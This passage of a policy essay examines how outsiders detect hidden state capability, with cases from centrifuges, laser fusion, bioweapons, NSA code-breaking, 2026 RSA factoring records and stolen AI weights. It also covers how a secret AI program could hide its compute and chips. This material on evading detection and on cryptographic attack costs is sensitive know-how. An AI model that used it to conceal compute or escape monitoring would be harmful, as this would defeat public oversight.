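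The government began building its own centrifuge plant in Ohio in the late 1970s and abandoned it in 1985. By then it had put up two of six planned process buildings and briefly run a first set of machines, enough for 15 percent of those two buildings' planned capacity. Nuclear Engineering International puts the cost of the program at more than $3 billion over 20 years. Despite the state's hundredfold improvement, the United States still had no working centrifuge industry. Waters attributes the cancellation to falling demand, too many enrichment plants worldwide and a promising new laser method, so secrecy was at most one cause.

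The secret program did produce one clear public benefit. Norman Anderson, a biologist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, worked with the program's engineers and the drug company Eli Lilly on a centrifuge that removed egg debris from influenza vaccine. With the purer vaccine, doctors could safely vaccinate young children and people over 60 for the first time.

The restrictions were meant to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, and it is hard to tell how well they worked. In a 1964 memo to Seaborg, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara wrote that technology controls could "only retard, not prevent" the spread, but he thought the delay was worthwhile. The most damaging leak came from Urenco, the European consortium, where A. Q. Khan gained access to centrifuge designs and took them to Pakistan. Banning an open American industry did not prevent that leak, though such an industry might have added others,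 perhaps of better machines.

### KMS Fusion

In laser fusion, light strikes a tiny sphere of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The surface boils away so violently that it drives the rest inward, and if the fuel becomes dense and hot enough, its nuclei fuse and release energy. A hydrogen bomb also compresses its fuel before burning it, so research on a possible power source produced information that was classified from the moment it was created.

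Keith Brueckner, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, calculated this compression after a 1968 Soviet conference where everyone had discussed only heating the fuel. He had advised the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in 1953 and knew how hydrogen bombs worked. He took the idea to KMS Industries, a small Michigan company whose founder, Keeve Siegel, was willing to finance it. Brueckner recalled in *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (Wellerstein, 2008) that AEC security officials told him in 1969 that the work was classified and he had to stop. By his account, he and Siegel appealed to the commissioners, who eventually let the company continue.

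The AEC had just dropped a draft regulation on private research that would have covered this case. It went back to no-cost contracts, under which a company pays for its own research but accepts the government's secrecy rules. KMS Fusion, the subsidiary that did the work, hired about 40 scientists and raised money from an oil company.

The state had a head start that Brueckner didn't know about. Ray Kidder, a physicist at the government's Livermore laboratory, told Wellerstein that Livermore had been working on laser fusion since about 1960, which would put it roughly eight years ahead of Brueckner. A scientist at Los Alamos accused Brueckner of stealing the idea. Inverse, citing Wellerstein, reports that Brueckner's patent applications led the government to declassify the early research of John Nuckolls at Livermore. Nuckolls and his colleagues described laser compression in *Nature* in September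 1972.

Brueckner was upset by that paper because it discussed things that secrecy had kept out of his own publications. A government laboratory that wanted credit for a discovery could get it declassified more easily than a private company could. One of Brueckner's patents, filed in July 1970, was not granted until October 1981. Looking back almost 40 years later, he thought the AEC had been strict but fair and had delayed the company by only a few months. Wellerstein notes that Brueckner's letters from the time seem less friendly.

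The company's bigger problem was physics. In May 1974 it announced that it had produced neutrons from fusion, but it had calculated that about 1 kilojoule of laser energy would ignite the fuel, and that estimate turned out to be about a thousand times too low. Livermore's National Ignition Facility needed about 2 megajoules to achieve ignition in 2022. Brueckner left in 1974, and Siegel died the next year while testifying to Congress about the project. KMS Fusion, which had begun as a competitor to the state's laboratories, survived as a contractor to the same government program. Congress's auditors at GAO credited it in *The Participation of KMS Fusion, Inc* (1978) with unique contributions to making the tiny fuel targets.

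### Artificial stars for telescopes

Air of different temperatures bends starlight by different amounts, which blurs the view from telescopes on the ground. In visible light, a perfect 10-meter telescope could distinguish details about 12 thousandths of an arcsecond apart, but the atmosphere makes the limit at least 50 times worse. The astronomer Horace Babcock openly proposed a way to correct this, now called adaptive optics, in 1953. The system measures how the air distorts the light of a bright star and bends a small mirror many times a second to cancel the distortion. The star has to appear very close to the object under study, and in visible light less than 1 percent of the sky has a suitable one. Where there is none, astronomers can use a laser to create an artificial star.

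In 1981, Julius Feinleib, who worked for a Massachusetts optics company, sent the Pentagon's research agency a classified proposal to create an artificial star with a laser, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Making Stars to See Stars* (1992). The laser would light up ordinary air molecules 4 to 10 kilometers above the telescope. Light from so low a point spreads out on its way down, so it passes through a cone of air instead of the full column that a real star's light crosses. The resulting error grows with the telescope's diameter *D* as *D*^(5/3), so doubling the diameter more than triples the error. In another classified report in 1982, the physicist Will Happer suggested a better target, the natural layer of sodium atoms 90 to 100 kilometers up. A yellow laser tuned to sodium can make this layer glow more than 10,000 times as brightly as air would at that height.

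The military wanted sharper pictures of satellites and a way to aim laser weapons through the atmosphere. Some people at the meeting where Happer presented his idea regretted that they could not tell astronomers about it. Renaud Foy and Antoine Labeyrie of a French observatory publicly proposed artificial guide stars in 1985 without knowing of the secret work. Laird Thompson and Chet Gardner of the University of Illinois then began trying to build one.

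| Step | Secret US program | Open research |
|---|---|---|
| Idea proposed | 1981 and 1982 | 1985 |
| Laser beacon used to measure distortion | 1983 | Not before declassification |
| Sodium beacon tested | December 1984 | January 1987, too poorly focused for measurements |
| Image corrected with a laser beacon | August 1988 | Not before declassification |

Civilian astronomers were only three or four years behind the military in ideas, but much further behind in working equipment. When the government declassified most of the research in May 1991, the Air Force's first measurements were about eight years old. The Illinois astronomers were still preparing to make theirs, having lost two years to a break in funding. The military program had deformable mirrors with hundreds of moving parts, and in 1989 it had continuously corrected the image from a 1.5-meter telescope, making it about ten times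 sharper.

Robert Fugate, who led the Air Force work, said that scientists inside the program pushed for its release so that astronomers would not have to reinvent it and taxpayers would not pay for it twice. They expected the duplication because they read the open journals and talked to an official at the National Science Foundation, which funded astronomy. Fugate thought that release would probably have been impossible without the end of the Cold War. The Pentagon had also canceled the laser weapon that needed the technology. Even then, approval for the release took about a year. *Revolutionary Imaging*, by Air Force historian Duffner, recounts that Fugate himself told astronomers about the work at a conference in Seattle.

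Astronomers gained proof that the method worked, which led the European Southern Observatory to give its own project higher priority. Astronomers also expected to receive a correction system left over from a canceled military experiment. The Independent later reported that they had won 24 nights on the Air Force's 1.5-meter telescope and that the University of Arizona had received a $5 million grant for a research center.

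It is hard to say how many years secrecy delayed astronomers. The Keck II telescope in Hawaii became the first of the 10-meter class to correct an image with a laser guide star only in 2003, twelve years after declassification. By then the delay was due to suitable lasers being expensive and difficult to build, not to secrecy. The military equipment also didn't fit astronomers' needs exactly, since following a satellite requires a system 10 to 100 times faster than one that follows a star. European astronomers had meanwhile made good progress in open research using natural stars, and had regularly used a correction system on a 3.6-meter telescope in Chile since April 1990.

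### The recombinant DNA pause and the Soviet weapons program

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. In July 1974, a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and experiments that would put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into bacteria. No law required anyone to comply, but researchers generally did. In February 1975, scientists from many countries, including the Soviet Union, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976.

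The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972. Soon afterward, its leaders secretly approved a large expansion of its weapons research, and by 1974 they had created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that did much of the work. At its height, the whole program employed tens of thousands of people. One of its aims was to make disease-causing bacteria resistant to antibiotics, the sort of experiment that Berg's committee had asked scientists to put off.

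Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons program but badly underestimated it until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He described work on antibiotic-resistant plague and an organization much larger than analysts had assumed. He was the first senior insider to expose the expanded program, which had been running for about 15 years. British and American leaders raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev before the public heard much about it. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former second-in-command, moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed and added to Pasechnik's account.

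Soviet leaders made their decision before Berg's letter appeared, so the dates do not support the idea that they took advantage of the scientists' pause. Soviet scientists had already persuaded them that the country was falling behind in molecular biology and that the new genetics had military uses. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues also believed the United States was hiding a similar program, although President Nixon had ended American work on biological weapons in 1969. The pause lasted only about seven months and covered a small part of the field, so it gave anyone little chance to get ahead. The case is good evidence that a state can hide a huge program behind a civilian front, but it is almost no evidence on whether a ceiling would cause one.

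### The anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, which had a military biological facility. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence analysts suspected that the facility had released anthrax into the air, but they had little evidence they could make public.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned against biological weapons, examined the question for the US government in 1980 and later discussed it with Soviet doctors. In 1988, several of them came to the United States and presented case details and autopsy evidence for the meat explanation. Meselson and many other scientists found it plausible. Anthrax does spread through meat, and the outbreak had lasted for weeks, longer than many experts expected after a single release. Meselson and the other scientists were wrong, partly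 because almost all their evidence came from the government that was hiding the cause.

The answer came after the Soviet Union collapsed. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes from the autopsies, which showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. Meselson took a team to the city in 1992. They interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been during the day on April 2, 1979. Most were in a narrow strip running about 4 kilometers south from the military facility, and animals had died of anthrax in villages as far as 50 kilometers away along the same line. Weather records showed the wind had blown in that direction that day. The team published the results in *Science* in 1994, fifteen years after the outbreak.

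Outside scientists could settle the question once they had independent access, and they corrected their own mistake. But they depended on physical evidence that officials had failed to destroy. If a secret AI model failed dangerously inside a classified network, the only evidence might be logs controlled by its operators.

### The 2014 pause on virus research

In October 2014, the US government stopped new funding for certain experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease in mammals. It also asked scientists already doing such work to pause voluntarily. The head of a funding agency could grant an exception if the research was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security. In December 2017, case-by-case review replaced the pause.

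The pause is a rare example of a research ceiling with a state exemption in its published text. The public could read the conditions for the exemption, but officials decided whether a project met them. The exemption alone doesn't show that any secret work continued under it. Reporters revealed in 2001 that US agencies had run secret biodefense projects, but those were earlier and separate from the pause. Unlike a commercial ceiling, the pause limited government funding and did not cover privately funded research.

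### Whether the state needed the people it restricted

Restricting outsiders did little to slow a state that had its own experts and equipment. The AEC's contractors had overtaken private centrifuge companies before the AEC shut those companies out. The Air Force built on Babcock's published idea but developed the laser method without help from the astronomers of the 1980s. Secrecy mainly led those astronomers to repeat the Air Force's work slowly and with less money.

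The Soviet biological weapons program depended more on outsiders, because it used genetic methods that Western scientists had invented and published. A ten-year halt to open molecular biology would probably have slowed it, for the same reason that a training cap would slow a state AI program that relies on public research. The AEC also found that it needed outsiders, but only when it wanted private companies to build enrichment plants. It had kept those companies away from centrifuges, so they had to start by studying the technology.

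A training cap on AI would restrict the companies whose researchers and computers the US government needs most, so officials could not shut them out and rely on contractors who were already ahead. The government would more likely treat these companies as the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) treated KMS Fusion. The AEC first told the company to stop its fusion work, then let it continue at its own expense under a contract that kept the results secret. Similar contracts with AI companies would in effect exempt their government work from the cap.

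## Estimates from outside and leaks of secret capability

Most of what historians know about secret centrifuges, telescope optics and weapons laboratories comes from files that governments opened later. Until then, outsiders have to estimate the size of a secret capability or wait for a leak. They have calculated what a secret attack would cost, measured missiles in television footage, and looked for the buildings and power lines that a hidden program would need. Several of these estimates were useful, but few have been checked directly.

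### The price of breaking 1024-bit key exchange

The best-documented estimate concerns the NSA. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) updated their 2015 study of Diffie-Hellman key exchange. In this exchange, two parties publicly agree on a large prime *p*, and each sends the other a number calculated from a secret one. Working backward from that number to the secret is known as the discrete logarithm problem, and an eavesdropper who can solve it for either party can read the messages that follow.

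Most of the computation in the fastest known attack depends only on the prime *p*. An attacker can do that part once, store the results, and then break any exchange that uses the same prime with little extra computation. This mattered because programmers had built the same few primes into millions of machines.

The researchers first tried the attack on 512-bit primes, which many servers still supported because of the American export limits of the 1990s. After a week of preparation for each prime, they could break a single exchange in about 70 seconds. In 2015, 8.4 percent of popular secure websites still accepted keys of this size, about 15 years after the government dropped the limit.

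For the 1024-bit primes in general use, they had to extrapolate. The running time of the method grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln *p*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *p*)^(2/3)),

so going from 768 to 1024 bits multiplies the work by about 1,220. In 2016, another team completed a 768-bit calculation with about 4,900 core-years of computing, where a core-year is the work one processor core does in a year. Multiplying the two figures gives about 6 million core-years. Factoring an RSA key of the same length takes less work:

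| Target | 768 bits, core-years | 1024 bits, core-years |
|---|---|---|
| One RSA key | 900 | 1.1 million |
| One shared prime for key exchange | 4,900 | 6.1 million |

A state could cut the cost by designing chips for the job. Adrian and colleagues estimated that three million custom chips for the longest stage would cost $8 million and hardware for the next stage would cost $5 million, so about $13 million would buy machines that could prepare one prime a year. That was less than a tenth of their 2015 estimate of hundreds of millions of dollars, although nobody had learned anything new about the NSA's equipment.

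The researchers predicted in 2015 that the 768-bit calculation would take 37,000 core-years, about 7.5 times what the 2016 team needed. The 1024-bit figure rests on the formula, and they warn that such estimates are often wrong by a factor of ten. But the conclusion that the NSA could afford the attack is much more certain than the price, because even $130 million would be little more than 1 percent of the fiscal year 2012 budget of $10.5 billion for the US government's cryptologic program, which includes the NSA.

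The researchers scanned the internet in early 2015 and found that an eavesdropper who prepared one 1024-bit prime could read connections to 18 percent of the most popular secure websites. Preparing a second would expose connections to about two thirds of virtual private network (VPN) servers, which companies and governments use to send private traffic over public lines, and about a quarter of the servers that administrators log into remotely. These are shares of servers, so the share of traffic exposed could have been higher or lower.

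### Leaked papers as a check on the estimate

The calculation showed only that the NSA could have bought such machines. To find out whether it had, Adrian and colleagues turned to files that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, gave to journalists in 2013. The leaked budget request for that year included increases of more than $100 million each for two code-breaking programs, to $247 million and $360 million. Either increase would have paid for the machines several times over, but the money could also have been for something else.

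Other leaked documents describe how the NSA decrypted VPN traffic. The agency needed both sides of the opening key exchange and any password the two ends had shared in advance, which is what an attacker who could compute discrete logarithms would need. The method also seemed to work on a wide range of VPNs, so it probably did not depend on breaking into each one. This evidence suggests but does not prove that the NSA was computing discrete logarithms. One document mentions malicious software in routers that let the agency decrypt traffic without capturing the opening exchange, so it had at least one other method.

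Two years before the first estimate, Schneier (2013) considered the same budget papers in *How Advanced Is the NSA's Cryptanalysis—And Can We Resist It?*. In those papers, the director of national intelligence referred to investment in "groundbreaking cryptanalytic capabilities". Schneier doubted that this meant a practical attack on the ciphers that encrypt the messages themselves. Trying every key was practical only for keys somewhat shorter than 80 bits, so a secret method would have to remove at least 48 bits of difficulty from a 128-bit key, using very little known text. He thought a secret advance in public-key cryptography was more likely, and he recommended longer keys.

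If Adrian and colleagues are right about the VPNs, the NSA needed only a large budget and the knowledge that millions of machines shared a few primes, not new mathematics. Mathematicians already knew that one calculation could serve for many exchanges, but most of the engineers who chose the primes did not. A hidden gap can therefore come from spending on a published idea, and outsiders who look only for secret discoveries will miss it.

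### The RSA records of September 2026

Public records give a lower bound on what a state can do, because an intelligence agency can use any published method. For RSA, the record is the longest challenge number that anyone has publicly factored. Factoring is related to the key-exchange problem, and the fastest methods for the two share most of their steps. But an attacker must factor each RSA key separately, whereas one calculation on a shared prime lets the attacker break every exchange that uses it.

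On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number, breaking a record that had stood since February 2020, according to *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (Gudipati, 2026). Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with the company's Claude model and posted both factors online (Weis, 2026, *RSA-896*). *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reported that Weis ran the calculation on idle graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also train AI models. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), it took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. That is equivalent to around 1,100 GPUs running the whole time.

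By the running-time formula, a 1024-bit RSA key is about 30 times harder to factor than Weis's number, so it would take roughly 900 GPU-years. A 1024-bit prime for key exchange might take 5,000 GPU-years, if the ratio between the two problems is the same on GPUs. Both figures could easily be off by a factor of ten, but they suggest that a company with a large data center could now carry out an attack that seemed to require a state in 2015. *Is RSA broken?* (2026) calculates that a 2048-bit RSA key, the usual modern minimum, is still about 35 billion times harder to factor than the current record.

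Researchers have also found ways to attack 1024-bit keys that cost less than factoring them. Schneier (2026) described a team that forged 1024-bit RSA signatures with 1,380 core-years of computing, using a method other researchers published in 2007. The method works only on signatures without the usual formatting and does not recover the key. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that in November, the company's AI agents and the cryptographers working with them made such forgeries cheaper and found a cheaper way to factor 1024-bit keys.

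Anyone can verify a factoring record by multiplying the two factors, which makes it unusually strong proof of a capability. But no one can tell from the factors how they were found. Lu used Cognition's Devin agent, but Scientific American at first reported that he had seemingly used no AI.

The record's history also shows how loose a lower bound can be. The public record stood for six and a half years, then rose twice in about two weeks because people adapted existing software to GPUs. *Is RSA broken?* attributes the progress to faster engineering rather than new mathematics. An outsider who judged the NSA by the record in August 2026 would have underestimated what a few people with spare hardware could do, let alone what the agency could do.

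### Television footage of the Patriot missile

Governments can also exaggerate a secret capability. During the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army fired Patriot missiles at the Scud missiles that Iraq launched at Israel and Saudi Arabia. In March 1991 the Army reported that 96 percent of its attempts had succeeded. It lowered the figure to 69 percent in May and to 59 percent in April 1992, but kept the underlying studies classified. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), a review that grew out of an American Physical Society panel, counted about 44 engagements, where an engagement is all the Patriots fired at one Scud.

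Theodore Postol and George Lewis, two scientists at MIT, checked the Army's claims against television crews' tapes. In *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (1993), they measured how far each Scud appeared from the fireball of the exploding Patriot, which they used as a fixed point in the sky. A television camera takes 30 pictures a second, and a Scud high in the atmosphere traveled about 2 kilometers a second, so it moved up to 70 meters between pictures. A Patriot had to explode within 5 to 10 meters of its target to destroy it.

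The tapes were therefore too coarse to confirm a hit, but they could prove a wide miss. Lewis and Postol counted a clear miss only when the gap between the fireball and the Scud was at least the distance travelled in three video frames. They found 24 clear misses in 32 attempts. In the other eight, the fireball covered the Scud, so they looked for other signs, such as a flash from the Scud's warhead exploding on the ground. With additional tapes that showed only part of an engagement, they eventually scored 29 engagements. They found 28 failures, one case they could not decide and no destroyed warhead.

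These scores contradict the Army's. The Army's 59 percent success rate in 44 engagements means about 26 successes. Postol and Lewis counted at least 26 failures, after allowing for tapes that may show the same event twice, so at most 18 engagements, or 41 percent, could have been successes.

GAO, Congress's auditor, reviewed the classified files on the Patriot missile. Its report, *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in about 9 percent of engagements and weaker evidence in another 16 percent. For the rest, GAO said, nobody had the data to tell whether the Patriot had failed. Crews had mostly run the system without recorders, apparently because they feared the recorders would cause malfunctions. In Saudi Arabia, a single engineer had inspected the ground for about a third of the engagements, days or weeks later, often after workers had filled in the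 craters. The Army still counted an absence of reported damage as a sign of success.

GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) concluded that the television footage could not establish how many Scuds the Patriots had hit or missed, but the auditors relied on interviews with experts and did no technical review of the tapes. Sullivan and colleagues reviewed the method and rejected most of the objections to it, because the slow cameras and flat pictures limited what the tapes could show about near hits but not about wide misses. They thought Postol and Lewis were wrong about why the Scuds glowed. A rebuttal, *Response to Science & Global Security Article*, argued that the criteria for success made a failing score almost inevitable.

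The footage is good evidence that the Army's 59 percent was too high, and weaker evidence that the true figure was zero. Classified files were no better than news tapes in this case, because the Army had never collected the right data. But the method requires a capability that operates in public view, like the missiles that reporters filmed over Riyadh from hotel roofs. It wouldn't work for an AI model sorting intercepted messages, because outsiders couldn't observe it.

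### Chips, power and staff as signs of a secret AI program

An AI program would leave other traces, because training a frontier model takes a lot of equipment. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) judge that countries can probably see a good deal of each other's AI projects as long as training requires many thousands of advanced chips. They warn that this could change.

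Electricity use is the hardest trace to disguise. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a cluster of 100,000 chips draws 150 megawatts, about as much as 125,000 American homes. A site that size needs a large substation or its own power plant. It also needs rows of cooling units, which are visible in commercial satellite images. Epoch AI uses such images, along with building permits and company announcements, to estimate the size of the largest data centers.

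These methods measure a building's size much better than its purpose. The same cluster could train a new model, run an old one for customers or simulate the weather. The US weapons laboratories already have supercomputers with tens of thousands of chips for simulating nuclear explosions, and an outsider could not tell from the power supply if some of these machines began training AI instead. Even a perfect count of the chips would leave out a program's training methods and classified data, so two programs that use the same amount of electricity could differ greatly in capability.

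Advanced chips are also traceable because few companies can make them. An investigator could add up production and subtract every chip whose location is known, but the number left over would reveal little about any single program. Suppose manufacturers had sold 10 million advanced chips and trackers could find 90 percent of them. The missing million could be in ten secret clusters of 100,000 chips each, or they could all belong to ordinary companies that had not reported them.

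Staff are harder to count but may give an earlier warning. Flyorov inferred the American atomic bomb project after noticing that physicists had stopped publishing. Outsiders might similarly detect an AI program if a group of well-known researchers left their companies for employers they would not name. This clue would have been clearer ten years ago, when the leading companies published most of their research. A researcher who already works in secret at a company can move to a government project without outsiders seeing any change.

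Several weak clues can add up to a strong one. If power, buildings, chips and staff each had a 30 percent chance of exposing a program within a year, and these chances were independent, the overall chance would be

1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76 percent.

If each of four traces had a 10 percent chance of being detected, the chance of detecting at least one would be only 34 percent. The real chances are not independent, because one good cover story can explain several traces at once. A government that announced a new center for climate research would have an innocent explanation for the building, the chips and the electricity.

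Researchers who study how countries could verify an AI agreement mostly want to replace such guesswork with declarations. A typical proposal would have governments register advanced chips, let inspectors visit data centers and have the chips record what they compute. This could work well for declared sites, but intelligence agencies or whistleblowers would still have to find undeclared ones. Barnett and Scher list even the monitoring of known computers among their open questions. The plans are meant to let governments check each other, so two governments could each know the size of the other's program without telling their citizens.

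### What a small or dispersed program could hide

Under the same assumption, a program with 1,000 chips would need about 1.5 megawatts, which an existing laboratory or military base could supply without new power lines. The program could not train a frontier model from scratch in a reasonable time, but it could run one that a company had already trained, adapt it with classified data and connect it to secret tools. Privileged access, the quickest route to a stronger state tier, would therefore leave the fewest physical traces.

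A state could also split a larger program among many buildings. From orbit, a hundred sites with 1,000 chips each would look much less suspicious than one cluster of 100,000. The sites would have to exchange large amounts of data during training, which slows the work, although developers have found methods that need less communication. More people would also have to know about the program, which would increase the risk of a leak.

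Commercial data centers may offer better cover than either arrangement. Amazon has run classified computing services for American intelligence agencies for more than a decade. If a government rented part of a company's data center, satellite images and power records would show what looked like ordinary commercial use. Under a training cap, regulators would presumably notice that an idle cluster was busy again, but the law might forbid them to say so.

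Investigators can also infer capabilities that don't exist. In the late 1950s, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have several hundred intercontinental missiles within a few years, based partly on what Soviet factories could in theory produce. After satellites had photographed much of the country, a September 1961 estimate put the number of launchers at 10 to 25. By then the supposed "missile gap" had helped justify a large American buildup. Estimating a rival's secret AI program from its chip supply could lead to the same mistake, because the supply indicates only what the rival could build.

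### Spy-satellite pictures in 1984 and 2019

Leaks can replace an estimate with direct evidence. In 1984, Samuel Morison, an analyst at a US naval intelligence center, gave the magazine *Jane's Defence Weekly* three secret satellite pictures of a Soviet shipyard building an aircraft carrier. The pictures came from a KH-11, then America's newest type of spy satellite, and showed the public for the first time how sharp its images could be. A court convicted Morison of espionage the following year.

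The Soviet government had less to learn from the photographs leaked in 1984, because a former CIA employee had sold it a manual for the KH-11 satellite in 1978. For six years, Soviet officials knew what the satellite could do while the American public did not. A gap between public and secret capability can stay hidden in this way after the military reason for hiding it has weakened, because the public does not find out what foreign spies have stolen.

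In 2019, President Trump posted a picture on Twitter of the site of a failed rocket launch in Iran. Amateur satellite watchers compared the shadows and the angle of view with the orbits of known satellites and identified the likely source as USA 224, a large American spy satellite. They estimated that the picture showed details about 10 centimeters across, which is consistent with the physical limit on a telescope's resolution. A telescope with a mirror of diameter *D* cannot separate details closer than about 1.22 × λ ÷ *D* in angle, where λ is the wavelength of light. For the 2.4-meter mirror that outsiders generally assume, the limit from 300 kilometers away is about 8 centimeters.

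American companies could then sell images at 25 centimeters, so the state's pictures were about 2.5 times finer. In the late 1960s, the difference had been more than 16-fold. The comparison is rough, because the president seems to have posted a photograph of a printed page, and the original may have been sharper. One picture also doesn't show how many such images the satellites could take in a day, or what they could record in the dark. The comparison is still the best public evidence that the gap in satellite images narrowed.

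### What the Snowden papers revealed and left out

Snowden's files included budgets, internal presentations and descriptions of surveillance programs. They also revealed a project that spent about $250 million a year to make commercial products easier for the NSA to read, partly by influencing their design. This supports Schneier's 2013 view that the agency got most of its results from badly made products and cooperative companies, and less from superior mathematics.

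The Snowden files mostly showed what the NSA could do but seldom how. They gave its code-breaking budgets without the methods, so Adrian and colleagues had to infer how the VPN attack might work. Journalists also published only part of what they received, and Snowden could copy only what he had access to. The agency presumably kept its most sensitive work on systems that fewer people could use.

In principle, outsiders could estimate how much they are missing by comparing leaks. Suppose one leak revealed 40 programs, an independent second leak revealed 30, and 10 appeared in both. The second leak would have found a quarter of the programs in the first, which suggests that it also found a quarter of all programs, for a total of

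40 × 30 ÷ 10 = 120.

Outsiders would know of 60 programs and could infer another 60. But real leaks are not independent, because two employees are both more likely to see widely shared programs than closely guarded ones. Their leaks therefore overlap more than independent leaks would, which makes the estimate too low. A program that no potential leaker had seen would not affect the calculation.

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

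The satellite pictures showed what a satellite could do, but nobody could build one from them. The EternalBlue leak, by contrast, released a working NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing to take control of other people's computers. Former NSA employees later told reporters that the agency had used it for more than five years. On April 14, 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue and other tools for anyone to download.

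Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, apparently after a warning from the NSA, but many organizations had not installed it. On May 12, four weeks after the publication, a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread by itself between computers, encrypting files and demanding payment. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted around a third of England's hospital trusts, which had to cancel thousands of appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

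A leaked tool is better evidence of a state's capability than a leaked budget, because outsiders can test the tool. Security researchers could measure exactly what EternalBlue did within days, but they could not tell how many similar tools the NSA had kept or whether this was one of its best. The leak also led to heavy damage, most of it to the public rather than to the agency that had kept the flaw secret.

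### A copied AI model

Anyone who copied an AI model's parameters could run the model, so a theft would transfer the capability, as the EternalBlue leak did. A trillion parameters at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. The thief would also need suitable chips and perhaps the software that lets the model use tools. A foreign government would have both, and a private group could rent the chips.

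A stolen model would be harder to contain than EternalBlue. Microsoft's patch fixed the flaw that EternalBlue exploited, so every computer that installed the patch was safe from that attack. No update could disable copies of a model on other people's machines. Defenders could fix the flaws found with the model, but anyone with a copy could keep using it to find new ones. They could also use it for work unrelated to hacking, including developing its successor.

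The effect of a stolen model on the hidden gap between public and state AI would depend on what the thief did with it. A foreign intelligence service would probably keep the theft secret, so its own government's AI would improve while the public learned nothing. If someone posted the parameters online, public AI would reach the level of the leaked model, and independent researchers could measure what the government had been using, provided the cap on public AI allowed them to run it.

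Anyone testing a leaked model would be measuring an old one. If a state program doubled its time horizon every 3.6 months and the leaked model was six months old, the program would already be about 3.2 times ahead on the day of the leak. If the public tier were then capped at the leaked model's level, the state program would be about ten times ahead six months later.

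## Statistical studies of secrecy and the research it shuts out

Economists have compared thousands of inventions and scientists, some cut off from other people's work and some not, to estimate how much restrictions hold back the research they shut out. Their best data come from secret patents in the Second World War, scientists separated by the First, and laboratory mice that became easier to use in the 1990s. None of these studies involves AI, but they have comparison groups, which the histories of ciphers and centrifuges lack. They also cover many cases, whereas a leak or declassified file describes one secret, usually a famous one.

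### Secret patents in the Second World War

Normally, an inventor publishes how an invention works and receives a temporary monopoly in return. In July 1940, Congress let the US patent office suspend this exchange by issuing secrecy orders, which forbade inventors to disclose their inventions and delayed their patents. By 1945 the office had issued about 11,200 orders, roughly one for every 25 patent applications, on inventions ranging from radar to synthetic rubber. It canceled nearly all of them on November 30, 1945.

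In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) used this mass release to measure how secrecy affected later invention. He found 8,475 of the secret applications in government archives, and 6,353 of them had become patents by 1979. He left out the atomic bomb project because its patents stayed secret after the war. He measured follow-on invention by counting citations, which are a patent's references to earlier, closely related patents.

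Comparing secret patents directly with open ones would be misleading, because officials had chosen the more important inventions. The secret patents eventually received more than 1.5 times as many citations as typical patents of the same type and year. Gross therefore compared long secrecy with short secrecy. An application filed in 1940 could remain secret for five years, but one filed in mid-1945 was free within months. If *s* is the share of secret patents that a later patent cited, and *o* is the same share for other patents in the same technology and filing year, the effect of a shorter period of secrecy is

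(*s*₁₉₄₅ − *o*₁₉₄₅) − (*s*₁₉₄₀ − *o*₁₉₄₀).

Among inventors without wartime research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited than those filed in 1940. Gross found no such pattern in a second comparison group, about 13,000 patents that officials had reviewed for secrecy and decided not to restrict. This makes it more likely that secrecy caused the difference, rather than some other feature of technology that interested the military.

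He also found no effect among contractors of the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran much of the government's wartime research. Contractors could get permission to share secret inventions with other trusted companies, so they may have kept building on each other's work while others had no access to it. If AI companies with government contracts could share results above a commercial ceiling, the harm from secrecy might similarly fall on universities, small companies and independent researchers.

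The lost citations were mainly from patents filed three or four years after the secret ones. Later patents cited both groups about equally, so inventors seem to have returned to the ideas once they could read about them. Companies with a high share of secret applications were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and this effect lasted longer, until at least 1960. It was strongest for small companies and those without government contracts. In 1944 and 1946, the chemical company Du Pont's product catalogs also contained almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents, but the difference had disappeared by 1949.

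The orders kept technology out of public view. Gross traced words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents and found that their use in books jumped in 1945, when the orders ended. He could not test whether foreign spies had learned about the technology earlier.

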